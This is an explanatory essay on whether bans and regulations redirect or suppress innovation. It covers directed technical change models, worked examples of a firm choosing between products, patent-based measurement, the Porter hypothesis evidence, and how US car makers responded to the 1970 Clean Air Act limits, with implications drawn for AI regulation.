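# Do bans on business models redirect innovation? The historical evidence and what it means for AI rules

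## How can a ban change what gets invented rather than reduce it?

When a government bans a profitable practice, or sets a standard that no firm can yet meet, firms may invent a substitute, give up, move the business abroad or carry on in secret. Economists study the effect on invention using the theory of directed technical change, which holds that prices, market size and rules determine which technologies firms develop. They have tested it mostly on energy, pollution and labour. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because governments are considering limits on unsafe AI products and on some of the ways firms earn money from personal data.

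Economists disagree about whether to steer AI. In July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and other economists published a short statement, "We Must Act Now", which asked for the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" towards complementing people. Nearly 2,000 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed it within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that nobody had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed the statement, argued that AI research is currently aimed at displacing people from work and needs to be redirected.

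Cochrane expanded on this objection in a Cato Institute podcast, arguing that anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure and then show that the rule would fix it. In practice, Cochrane argued, governments slow new technologies to protect people who earn a living from old ones, and it is hard to think of a case where steering got innovation going. When the interviewer suggested the advance purchase of mRNA vaccines, Cochrane accepted the example. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) raised the same concern about federal policy and called for light-touch rules that do not sacrifice AI innovation. By contrast, Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared patents before and after three large packages of European rules and concluded that regulation accompanied by subsidies redirects innovation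 without reducing it.

Acemoglu's claim is about the direction of invention, while Cochrane's is mostly about its amount, so the two camps are partly addressing different questions. A rule can change either the direction or the amount without changing the other.

### What a rule forbids, and what firms do about it

A business model is how a firm earns money, including what it supplies, who pays, and what they pay for. Two firms can offer the same phone map, with one earning money from subscriptions and the other from a surveillance-based business model, which means collecting data about people and using it to target, price, identify or score them. If surveillance-based models are banned, maps remain lawful, so the second firm can redirect its effort to maps funded another way, which it could not do if maps themselves were banned.

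A ban forbids a product or activity. A performance standard sets a required result, such as a maximum amount of a pollutant per kilometre, and lets firms choose the method. If lawmakers set the standard beyond what firms can achieve at the time, economists call it technology-forcing. A design standard prescribes or forbids a particular method. A tax leaves the activity legal but makes it more expensive. These categories overlap in practice. A strict performance standard bans every product that fails to meet it, and a ban on one cooling chemical works like a design standard for refrigerator makers, who may still keep food cold by any other means.

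When a rule constrains firms, it can have several effects. Redirection means that inventive effort moves from the restricted activity to a permitted alternative. Suppression means that effort in the field falls and nothing comparable replaces it. Relocation means that the restricted activity moves to a place or supplier the rule does not cover, and evasion means that it continues where the rule applies, but hidden or relabelled. In regrettable substitution, the firm finds a replacement that turns out to do similar or other serious harm. Someone who only counted inventions would score this as a success. All of these can happen at once in one industry, because firms have different alternatives.

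It also matters whether a rule leads to invention or only to adoption, the spread of techniques that already exist. Adoption may be enough for a government that wants cleaner air, but only invention bears on the claim that rules steer research. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) studies invention in American agriculture after 1964, when the United States ended the Bracero program, which had brought in Mexican workers for seasonal farm work. Earlier research had looked at whether farms adopted existing machines once the workers were gone. San found that inventors patented new ones, especially for the crops that had relied most on Mexican workers.

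### Why costs and markets steer invention

The idea that costs influence what people invent goes back at least to the British economist John Hicks. He wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices prompts inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive" (quoted in Acemoglu 2014, *Localized and Biased Technologies*). If wages rise, for example, a machine that saves labour is worth more, so more people try to build one.

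Hicks left open who does the inventing and how they get paid. In the 1960s economists tried to fill the gap by assuming that firms face a trade-off, in which faster progress in the use of labour means slower progress in the use of, say, capital. Acemoglu explains the difficulty with this approach. When a competitive firm chooses both its inputs and its technology, doubling everything more than doubles output, so the problem of maximising profit in general has no sensible solution. From 1998 onwards, economists avoided this by separating the inventor from the user. In these models, inventors hold a temporary monopoly on a machine and sell it to producers. Before they start, they pick the field where they expect the larger monopoly profit.

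*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two main forces that influence what gets invented. Inventors earn more from a machine that helps to make an expensive good, and this price effect draws invention towards whatever is scarce. They also earn more from a machine that many people can use, and this market-size effect draws invention towards whatever is abundant. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily buyers swap one good for the other. When the goods are close substitutes, scarcity raises the price only a little, so the market-size effect is stronger.

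Scarcity can encourage some inventions and discourage others. San illustrates this with two farm inventions. A tomato harvester lets fewer workers pick the same crop, so it becomes more valuable when workers are scarce. A fertiliser raises the harvest from a given area and number of workers, and is worth less when there are fewer workers to use it with. Similarly, a rule that makes personal data costly to collect would probably encourage AI methods that need little data and discourage those that need a lot.

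A third force is history. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, review a model of clean and dirty energy that Acemoglu and three co-authors published in 2012. Scientists decide each period which of the two to improve, and they compare the profits they can expect:

Πc / Πd = (ηc / ηd) × (pc / pd)^(1/β) × (Lc / Ld) × (Ac / Ad)

Here Π is expected profit, η the productivity of research, p the price of the energy, L the number of workers in the sector, A the level its technology has already reached, and β labour's weight in production. The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. The factors in the product are, in order, the ratio of research productivities, the price effect, the market-size effect and the head start. Scientists work on clean energy if the product exceeds 1.

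Workers also move to the more advanced sector, so a head start enlarges that sector's market. If clean and dirty energy are good substitutes and dirty energy starts far enough ahead, every scientist works on dirty energy. Its lead then grows, and the next generation of scientists has even less reason to switch. Economists call this path dependence. Hémous and Olsen explain that a better part for a solar panel has a much smaller market than a better part for a fossil fuel power plant.

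A tax on dirty energy can break the loop. To keep the formula simple, let the elasticity of substitution between the two energies be 3, let β be one half, and let research be equally productive in both sectors. With a tax of rate τ, the ratio comparing clean with dirty research is then (1 + τ)³ × (Ac / Ad) once prices and wages have adjusted. If clean technology is one eighth as productive as dirty, the ratio without a tax is 1/8 and nobody works on clean energy. A tax of 100 per cent raises the ratio to 1, and any higher tax moves all research to clean energy. Clean technology then improves while dirty technology stands still, and once the gap has closed, scientists will stay with clean energy even if the government drops the tax. If the gap has grown to 1/27 by the time the government acts, the tax has to exceed 200 per cent.

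A ban is the limiting case, a price so high that nobody would pay it. As τ grows without bound, clean research becomes the more profitable choice, however large the gap. Treating a rule as a cost is standard in this literature, and the simplest models of environmental regulation do the same (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). The analogy is imperfect because a firm can pay a tax and carry on, but under a ban it can carry on only by breaking the law or moving beyond its reach.

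The car industry offers decent evidence for the theory. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012) followed car patents across 80 countries and compared firms that faced different fuel prices because fuel taxes differed between the markets where they sold. Firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more in electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and less in combustion engines. Firms with a history of clean patents also went on to produce more of them, as did firms whose inventors worked in countries with many such patents, which is evidence of path dependence. But these firms were responding to price changes, and a ban is a much larger shock than any fuel tax in the data.

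The energy model assumes a fixed number of scientists, an assumption that deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Each scientist who takes up clean research must leave dirty research, so the model rules out any fall in total research effort. Hémous and Olsen acknowledge that the assumption is "not an innocuous" one, since a policy that raises clean innovation then also depresses dirty innovation and economic growth. The model is a good guide to where scientists go, given that they go somewhere, but it is little help with Cochrane's worry that they might stop. Addressing that worry requires a model in which firms can choose to build nothing.

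### A firm with two possible products

Suppose a firm can develop only one of two products. Product A earns 100 and costs 40 to develop, a net gain of 60. Product B earns 70 and costs 50, a net gain of 20. Without a ban, the firm develops A. If the government bans A and enforces the ban everywhere, the firm develops B instead and is 40 worse off. The ban redirects the firm to a product that was already worth developing, without making that product any more profitable.

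Now let B earn only 45. It would lose 5, so under the same ban the firm builds nothing, which is suppression.

If a share s of A's revenue stays lawful abroad, building A for foreign customers earns a profit of 100s − 40. This exceeds the 20 from the better version of B when s is above 0.6. If moving costs the firm 10, the threshold rises to 0.7.

Enforcement also affects whether a firm obeys the ban. Suppose a firm that defies the ban loses A's revenue with probability q. Its expected gain is 100(1 − q) − 40, which is more than 20 as long as q is below 0.4. If being caught also brings a fine of 100, the expected gain drops to 60 − 200q, and defiance pays only when q is below 0.2. With a one-in-four chance of detection, then, the firm will defy the ban unless there is a fine.

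The quality of the substitute changes these thresholds, as the same sums for the poorer version of B show.

| | B earns 70 | B earns 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban enforced everywhere | Firm builds B | Firm builds nothing |
| Firm relocates if the lawful share abroad exceeds | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Firm defies the ban if the chance of losing the revenue is below | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The same, with a fine of 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

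A firm with no good substitute for the banned practice has less to lose by moving beyond the ban's jurisdiction or breaking it, so a ban needs the widest reach and strictest enforcement where it is least likely to lead to anything new.

Adding path dependence to this static example shows how a ban's effect can last after the ban is lifted. Suppose that years of work on B raise its revenue to 90 and cut the cost of a new version to 25. B now nets 65, against 60 for an A that nobody has improved, so the firm would stay with B even if the government lifted the ban. The example also assumes that the firm knows about B from the start and values it correctly. The Porter hypothesis, that well-designed regulation triggers innovation that may more than repay the cost of complying, is more plausible for firms that overlook options like B.

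Whether the ban was a good idea also depends on the harm A does to other people, which the firm's loss of 40 leaves out. Suppose that harm is 50 and B does none. Then A is worth 10 to society and B is worth 20, so the ban is worthwhile even though the firm loses 40. If the harm is only 30, A is worth 30 and the ban leaves society 10 worse off. The ban breaks even when A's harm is 40, or 60 if the firm has no substitute worth building. If B itself does 25 of harm, A must do more than 65 for the ban to be worthwhile. A full comparison would also include whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay.

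With the same numbers, a tax equal to the harm leads to the right choice in both cases. If the harm is 50, the firm would keep only 10 from A after tax, so it switches to B, and if the harm is 30, it pays the tax and continues with A. A ban is right only if the government has judged the harm correctly beforehand, although a tax also requires somebody to measure the harm, and more precisely. A performance standard works well when the harm can be fixed. If engineers could remove it from A for 15, the firm would do that and keep 45, whereas a ban on A would leave it with 20.

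### How researchers measure innovation

Researchers cannot observe inventive effort directly, so they most often measure it by counting patents. Tomić and Dragičević use 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, for the usual reasons: patent offices have recorded them systematically for decades, in a form that can be compared between countries. They count applications rather than grants because the date of a grant depends on how busy the office is. They acknowledge that patents measure invention but not whether it reaches the market. Patent counts also leave out inventions that firms keep secret or cannot legally patent, which is a serious gap when the question is about business models.

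Many patents are worth very little, so Aghion and colleagues kept only inventions patented at all three major offices, the European, Japanese and American. That left about 6,500 clean and 18,500 dirty inventions since 1978. Other researchers weight each patent by how often later patents cite it. Such choices can reverse a result. Tomić and Dragičević found that privacy-technology patents grew by 23 per cent in the EU and 47 per cent in the United States after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. When they kept only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries, growth was 71 per cent in the EU and 44 per cent in the United States. This filter is meant to pick out valuable inventions, but it may favour the EU because European teams cross borders more easily than American ones, although a constant bias would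 affect growth rates less than levels.

Researchers also have to decide which patents belong to which technology. Some use the patent offices' classes. San searched the text of harvesting and mowing patents for the names of 16 crops and assigned each patent to the crop that appears first, then checked that crops with a larger market had more patents, as theory predicts. The choice of field also limits what a study can conclude. Patents in privacy technology cover the permitted alternative, so a rise in them is consistent with redirection but doesn't measure how much research the rule ended elsewhere.

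Spending on research and development avoids the problem of worthless patents, but high spending can go with poor results, and it is hard to assign to one technology. Tomić and Dragičević report that EU research spending rose from 1.98 per cent of GDP in 2015–17 to 2.19 per cent in 2019–22, while US spending rose from 2.78 to 3.41 per cent. They take the European rise as evidence against suppression, but the effect of one privacy law, in either direction, would hardly show up in the EU's total research spending.

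Counting new products, such as apps or medicines, comes closer to measuring what people use, but it gives trivial and important products the same weight and lags the research by years. Investment figures, such as those for venture capital, respond quickly because investors look ahead. But they leave out what large firms spend internally, and a fall may mean only that the money moved to a neighbouring field.

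None of these measures shows who was better off overall. San found that invention increased after the Bracero program ended, but farm values fell more in the counties that had depended most on the program.

### How researchers separate a rule's effect from coincidence

Patents in a field may rise after a ban for unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore need to estimate what would have happened without the ban, and two methods for doing so recur in the studies.

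Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose yearly patents on substitutes for a banned chemical rise from 20 to 60, while patents on comparable chemicals outside the ban rise from 20 to 30. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference between the two increases, 40 minus 10, or 30 patents a year. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban. Researchers cannot test that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the ban.

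Dugoua applied the method to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Dugoua counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. The comparison group was hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Mentions of the 14 molecules were few and flat until 1987. Afterwards, patents mentioning them rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500 per cent.

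Redirection can bias such a comparison. Suppose, in the invented example, that 5 of the new patents on substitutes came from chemists who would otherwise have patented in the comparison group. Without the ban, that group would have reached 35. The true gain for the substitutes is therefore 25, and the net addition to invention is 20 because the comparison group lost 5, but the method still gives an estimate of 30. The more researchers a ban draws from neighbouring fields, the more the method overstates what the ban added.

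The other method, synthetic control, constructs a comparison group instead of choosing one. The researcher takes several unaffected units, such as countries or chemicals, and weights them so that their average best tracks the affected unit in the years before the rule. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. With this method, Dugoua estimated an increase of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. The patent estimate is a third of the one from the earlier method, for the same treaty and molecules. Both patent estimates are large and positive, so the direction of the effect looks much more certain than its size.

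Tomić and Dragičević used synthetic control to study the European rules. For the GDPR, they compared the EU with a "synthetic EU" made up of 70 per cent United States and 30 per cent Japan, and the real EU's share in privacy technology ended up 4.6 percentage points lower. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the exercise for each of the 11 comparison countries as if it had adopted the rule. The EU's result ranked third of twelve, a probability of 0.25, which is not statistically significant. But with twelve cases the lowest possible probability is one in twelve, about 0.08, so the test could not have found an effect of any size significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The GDPR also binds American firms that serve Europeans, so the United States is an imperfect stand-in for a world without it.

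Tomić and Dragičević's other two cases are weaker. No combination of countries tracked the EU's green patents before the European Green Deal, the climate programme of 2019. For the AI Act, they date the shock to the Commission's 2021 proposal, although the EU adopted the Act only in 2024, and they have a single year of patents after the proposal. Large subsidies also came with both packages, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips alongside the AI Act, and these could explain a rise in patents. They present their results as a rejection of the belief that EU rules stifle innovation, but their test could hardly have detected such an effect, so it gives little support to either their conclusion or the opposite claim from Cochrane's side.

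## What is the Porter hypothesis, and how well has it held up?

In the example of the firm with two products, the ban on A cost the firm 40 because it already knew about B and had good reason to prefer A. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that firms often overlook their equivalent of B. In a short 1991 essay in *Scientific American*, he wrote that strict environmental rules do not inevitably hurt a country's firms against foreign rivals and "often enhance" those firms' advantage. Porter and van der Linde gave the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). Their claim, which economists now call the Porter hypothesis, is that well-designed standards can trigger innovations that partly or more than fully offset the cost of complying.

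### Why a firm might overlook a profitable improvement

Porter and van der Linde argue that firms can miss profitable ways to cut pollution because managers have limited attention and poor information. One large chemical producer thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. Economists often object that if cutting pollution were profitable, firms would do it without a rule. Porter and van der Linde reply that this is true only of firms that know all their options and choose perfectly among them.

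Their best evidence of overlooked savings comes from Green Lights, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Firms volunteered to review their use of electricity and received advice in return. Nearly 80 per cent of the lighting upgrades they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before joining. This is decent evidence that firms overlook profitable savings, but weaker evidence for regulation, because advice was enough to get these firms to act.

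Pollution is often wasted raw material, so a limit on it can help firms by making managers measure the waste. Managers also know that cleaner methods will be worth having and that rivals can't gain an edge by skipping the investment. A firm can often meet a lax limit by putting a filter on the end of the pipe, which only adds cost, while a strict limit may push it to redesign the process, which can save money. So Porter and van der Linde think the net cost of complying can fall as a rule gets stricter.

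One of their cases is 3M, the American manufacturer, which faced rules requiring many users of solvents in coatings to cut emissions by 90 per cent. It responded by developing water-based coatings. Another 3M plant, which coated tablets, spent $60,000 to switch from solvent to water. The switch saved the plant $15,000 a year on solvents and meant it didn't have to buy $180,000 of pollution-control equipment.

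Whether this was a $10 bill depends on the comparison. The switch was a bargain compared with buying the equipment. But without any rule the plant would have needed neither, so the choice would have been between doing nothing and spending $60,000 to save $15,000 a year. That takes four years to pay back, or a little over five if money costs 10 per cent a year, so a manager with better uses for the $60,000 could reasonably have said no.

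Porter and van der Linde also cite a survey of 29 chemical plants, which found that only one of 181 waste-reduction measures raised costs overall. But the plants had chosen these measures, and presumably passed over many that looked unprofitable. The plants also named waste disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation.

### Three versions of the claim

In 1997, Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, pointed out that people were using Porter's name for at least three different claims:

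- The weak version holds that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation.
- The narrow version holds that certain types of regulation do so, namely rules that set an outcome and leave the method to the firm.
- The strong version holds that firms normally miss some profitable opportunities, and that the shock of a new rule can lead them to innovations that comply with it and also raise profits.

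The weak version fits standard economics and implies that the rule costs the firm something, because a firm already making its best choice cannot do better with fewer choices. When a ban on A moves the firm to B and leaves it 40 worse off, only the weak version is true. The strong version requires that B can earn more than A and that the firm failed to see this.

### Do firms leave money lying about?

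Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, criticized the strong version. They accepted that offsets happen but called them special cases, because some of the hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States were bound to gain from a rule by luck. Porter and van der Linde had reported that Dow Chemical spent $250,000 on redesigning a process and saved $2.4 million a year. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, officials at Dow and three other firms on Porter and van der Linde's list told the critics that environmental protection was still a significant net cost to their companies. The critics also noted that in 1992 Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution and recovered less than $2 billion in offsets.

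Porter and van der Linde complained that cost figures of this kind include the cost of equipment such as filters but leave out gains that are harder to see, such as better yields. That is fair, but for offsets to cover the costs in 1992, the official estimate of offsets would have had to be more than fifty times too low.

Another objection is that regulators are unlikely to find profitable improvements that a firm's own managers cannot, since the managers know the plant better. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy* makes this argument, and also observes that industries seldom ask for tougher environmental rules, which is odd if such rules make them more competitive. Porter answers that regulators need not know where the savings are, because the rule only has to make managers look for them. But looking is costly too, and a fair test of the hypothesis would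 count the searches that found nothing.

Other economists have tried to explain, without assuming a clever regulator, how a rule could raise profits. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews their models. In one group, managers habitually put off improvements that the owners would want, because the manager bears the effort and risk now while the firm benefits later. In these models, a legal deadline ends the delay.

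Other models assume that managers are rational and rely on spillovers between firms. Suppose a cleaner process costs a firm 10 to develop and earns 7 for that firm and 7 for a rival that copies it. A firm that develops the process alone loses 3, so neither firm does it. If a rule makes both firms invest, each gains 14, pays 10 and ends up 4 ahead. A research subsidy could also get both firms to invest.

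The remaining reply is first-mover advantage. Firms that had to adapt early can sell their solutions in countries that later adopt similar rules. Porter and van der Linde cite Germany, where early recycling standards gave firms a lead in products with less packaging. They concede that the argument fails when other countries do not adopt similar rules. US law made American firms expert at cleaning up abandoned toxic waste sites, but that expertise is of little use abroad if no other country requires a similar clean-up.

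A model by David Popp, which Ambec and colleagues also describe, may explain why the case studies look so much better than the national accounts. A few research projects pay back many times their cost and most do not, so someone collecting case studies can find many firms that did profit from a rule even though the average firm lost.

### The weak version: do rules trigger innovation?

Jaffe and Palmer studied American manufacturing industries between 1973 and 1991. They tested whether industries that raised their spending on pollution control later spent more on research or obtained more patents, controlling for each industry's size, its permanent characteristics and changes that affected all industries in a given year. A 10 per cent rise in pollution-control spending was associated with a rise of about 1.5 per cent in research spending. They found little evidence of an effect on patents.

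The patent result may partly reflect the data. Jaffe and Palmer counted patents of every kind, and the patent office sorted them by technology rather than by the inventing firm's industry, so a carmaker's electronic fuel controller would probably count as an electronics patent. Studies that counted only environmental patents mostly found an increase. Brunnermeier and Cohen found a small but statistically significant one across 146 American industries between 1983 and 1992. A rise in environmental patents without a visible rise in all patents is consistent with redirection, but it could also mean that environmental patents were too few to move the total.

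Popp provided better evidence of causation by using the dates when the United States, Germany and Japan tightened their limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. After each country's rules, patents on the relevant control technology rose among that country's own inventors but not among foreign ones. If a general advance in the technology had caused the increase, foreign inventors should have patented more too.

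All this work has to measure how strict rules are, which is difficult. Jaffe and Palmer used compliance spending, which they acknowledge depends partly on how an industry responds. The 3M tablet plant, for example, spent $60,000 where a less inventive plant would have spent $180,000, so on this measure it looks only a third as heavily regulated. Innovative firms then appear to face lax rules, which biases the results against Porter. Old plants can also have high compliance costs under ordinary rules. Some researchers instead ask managers how strict they find the rules, but a struggling manager may find any rule strict.

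*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 58 papers in a meta-analysis and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation, though the effect varied by type of country and level of analysis. *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviewed the 84 most cited papers published on the hypothesis between 2016 and 2022 and found that researchers tested the weak version most and confirmed it most often.

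Pooling studies does not help if journals publish mainly the positive ones. Gechert et al. examined 24 meta-analyses from across economics and found significant publication bias in 17 of them. The corrected effect was also much closer to zero than economists commonly believed, or had the opposite sign, in 17 of the 24. Doucouliagos and Stanley (2008) compared 65 areas of economics and found selective reporting to be milder where theory allows an effect in either direction. This probably protects research on the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, since a negative result there supports one side of a well-known dispute. Research on the weak version has less protection because nearly everyone expects regulation to raise green innovation, and a study that finds no effect is more likely to go unpublished.

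The direction of the effect is still fairly certain, since it appears in different countries and with different measures, but its size is uncertain. These studies also don't show what happened to invention outside green technology.

### The narrow version: do flexible rules work better?

In theory, a flexible rule such as a pollution tax always gives a firm a reason to look for better methods, because every further tonne it avoids saves it money. Under a standard, that reason disappears once the firm complies. For example, until 1990 American utilities burning high-sulphur coal had to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke and gained nothing by removing more. Congress then introduced tradable permits, which a utility could sell if it polluted less. Popp followed the equipment at 186 plants from 1972 to 1997 and found that newly installed units removed a larger share of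 the sulphur dioxide under the permits.

Zhang and colleagues found that command-and-control regulation, which mandates limits or methods rather than using prices, was the most consistent and effective at driving green innovation. They count their results as support for the narrow version, although that version seems to predict the opposite. *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) found only five earlier studies comparing taxes and trading schemes with other rules. In three of them, stricter non-market rules were associated with more green patents, while taxes and trading schemes had no clear effect or a negative one.

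Herzer thinks a faulty measure could explain this. All three studies used an index of environmental strictness published in 2014 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The index counted guaranteed prices for renewable electricity as a market-based policy and government funding of clean-energy research as a non-market one. So a government that paid for research would appear to have strict standards that worked. The OECD separated out both kinds of support in a 2022 revision, and Herzer used the new index to study private spending on environmental research in 14 countries between 1990 and 2015. A one-point rise in the strictness of taxes and trading schemes was associated with about 38 per cent more spending, while emission limits and standards had no significant effect.

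This test is more suitable but small, with only 176 observations. Some countries contribute very few, and the sample leaves out the United States, Japan and Germany. The index also can't account for every unexpected result. Lanoie and colleagues used a survey of managers instead, and found that performance standards made firms more likely to invest in environmental research, while neither taxes nor technology standards had a significant effect.

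Part of the confusion comes from the word "flexible". Jaffe and Palmer count rules as flexible if they regulate outcomes rather than methods, while Herzer counts only prices as flexible. A performance standard is therefore flexible only by the first definition, so the survey result supports the narrow version under Jaffe and Palmer's definition but contradicts it under Herzer's. This may also be why reviewers disagree. Lah and Kotnik report that researchers reject the narrow version much more often than the weak one, while *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a review of 1,035 publications from 1993 to 2025, finds consistent support for the narrow version.

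The evidence moderately supports letting firms choose their own methods. Taxes and performance standards both allow this, but which works better is unsettled and probably depends on how high the tax is. A low tax gives firms a permanent but weak incentive, while a demanding standard works more like a very high tax.

### The strong version: does the innovation pay for itself?

Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on how environmental regulation affects productivity or competitiveness. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb see this as consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, which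 holds that strict but flexible rules make a country more competitive over time.

A less encouraging explanation for the same pattern could also be that a rule drives out the weakest firms. Suppose an industry has three equally large firms with productivity of 130, 100 and 70, an average of 100. A new rule raises the best firm to 132, lowers the middle one to 97 and drives the weakest out of business. The average rises to 114.5, although only one firm has gained. The average would also rise if firms moved their dirtiest and least productive work abroad.

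The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises a study by Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer that suggests something like this happens. They compared 10 manufacturing sectors in 17 countries between 1990 and 2009, and firms in 11 countries between 2000 and 2009. Tighter environmental policy was associated with faster productivity growth in the most advanced industries and did not significantly slow it in any. But among individual firms, only the most productive fifth gained, and the least productive half lost. The least productive firms were also less likely to survive, which the researchers think explains the difference between the industry and firm results. If so, the harm falls mainly on the weakest firms and does not fully show up in industry and country figures.

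The measured effect of environmental rules on productivity also depends on when it is measured. Dufour and colleagues studied 19 industries in Quebec from 1985 to 1988 and found that pollution-control investment reduced productivity growth. Lanoie and colleagues later studied 17 Quebec industries over a longer period, to 1994, and allowed for effects up to four years after the investment. Productivity fell in the first year, rose slightly in the second, and rose enough in the third and fourth to more than offset the loss. Studies that compare rules and productivity in the same year therefore miss the later gains. The gains were largest in industries that faced the most outside competition. This fits poorly with the theory that rules push complacent managers to improve, since competition should have done that already.

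Lanoie, Ambec and colleagues also tested the whole chain from rule to innovation to profit in a survey of more than 4,000 manufacturing facilities in seven countries. Firms that faced stricter rules innovated more, and the innovation improved their business performance. But for the average firm, the rules directly reduced performance by more than the innovation added.

So the strong version is true of some firms, and perhaps of some industries after a few years, but it doesn't reliably predict how a new rule will affect the typical firm. Governments can justify environmental rules without it. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* concludes that regulation raises firms' costs and lowers their productivity, but that the benefits to society appear much larger than the costs of compliance.

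Redirection doesn't require the strong version to be true either. The firm with two products turned to B even though B earned it less, and American inventors patented more farm machines after the Bracero program ended even though farm values fell. The strong version would change how firms feel about the rule afterwards. A firm that has found a more profitable method has no reason to go back, but one that is still 40 worse off would return to the old product if it could, and has a reason to move abroad, cheat or lobby for repeal.

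## What did car makers do when emission limits exceeded their technology?

Lawmakers have tried hardest to limit three pollutants in car exhaust. Hydrocarbons are unburnt fuel, carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns only partly, and nitrogen oxides form when an engine runs hot enough for the nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine. American car makers met the first limits, in the 1960s, by adjusting their engines. In January 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper titled "We've done the job—What's next?" to fellow engineers. According to *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016), Heinen doubted that exhaust did much harm, arguing that people in Los Angeles lived at least as long as other Americans, and thought further cuts would cost the country $10 billion.

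In the same year, the government sued the manufacturers for colluding to keep clean technology off the market. They settled by accepting a court order that, among other things, barred them from sharing unpublished research on emission controls.

### The 1970 law and its deadlines

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 required car makers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90 per cent from 1970 levels by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent from 1971 levels by 1976. The limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 of carbon monoxide and 0.4 of nitrogen oxides per mile. They were a performance standard, since firms could meet them by any method, and a technology-forcing one. Lawmakers knew that the technology did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association of emission-control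 suppliers.

Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives said that the 90 per cent cut in emissions "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to a passage quoted in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007).

The law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if car makers could not meet them, and the agency held hearings on that question between 1972 and 1975. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the 1969 court order made the question harder to answer, because firms could not share research and little information was available. The EPA therefore had to rely largely on companies that stood to gain if it believed the standards could not be met.

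In 1973 the government set weaker interim limits for 1975 cars. In 1977 Congress postponed the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile, starting in 1981. The original limit of 0.4 grams returned only with the standards that took effect from 1994, 18 years after the first deadline.

The industry was wrong that the limits would stop production, but it missed the original deadlines. It is hard to say how much of the delay was unavoidable, because a firm that expects Congress to move a deadline has less reason to hurry.

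### How the catalytic converter met the limits

Car makers fitted the first catalytic converters to 1975 models. A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe, coated inside with precious metals that make the pollutants react. These early converters added oxygen to leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, turning them into water and carbon dioxide.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to control because the catalyst has to remove oxygen from them. Engineers could also prevent them from forming by cooling the combustion, for example by feeding some exhaust back into the engine. But in the 1960s they had often made combustion hotter to burn more of the hydrocarbons, so cooling it threatened to undo that progress.

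The three-way catalyst treats all three pollutants in one canister, but it works well only if the engine gets almost exactly the amount of air needed to burn its fuel. Too much air leaves nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and too little leaves carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Cars therefore needed an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and an electronic controller to keep correcting the mixture. Three-way catalysts with these controls spread from 1981, when the stricter nitrogen oxide limit took effect. Johnson traces the computerised car largely to this work on emissions, a result nobody had anticipated in the 1970s.

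Converters also needed unleaded petrol. Oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and lead coats a catalyst and disables it. In 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts. No car maker could have arranged this alone, so the converter became practical partly because of a second rule, aimed at the oil industry.

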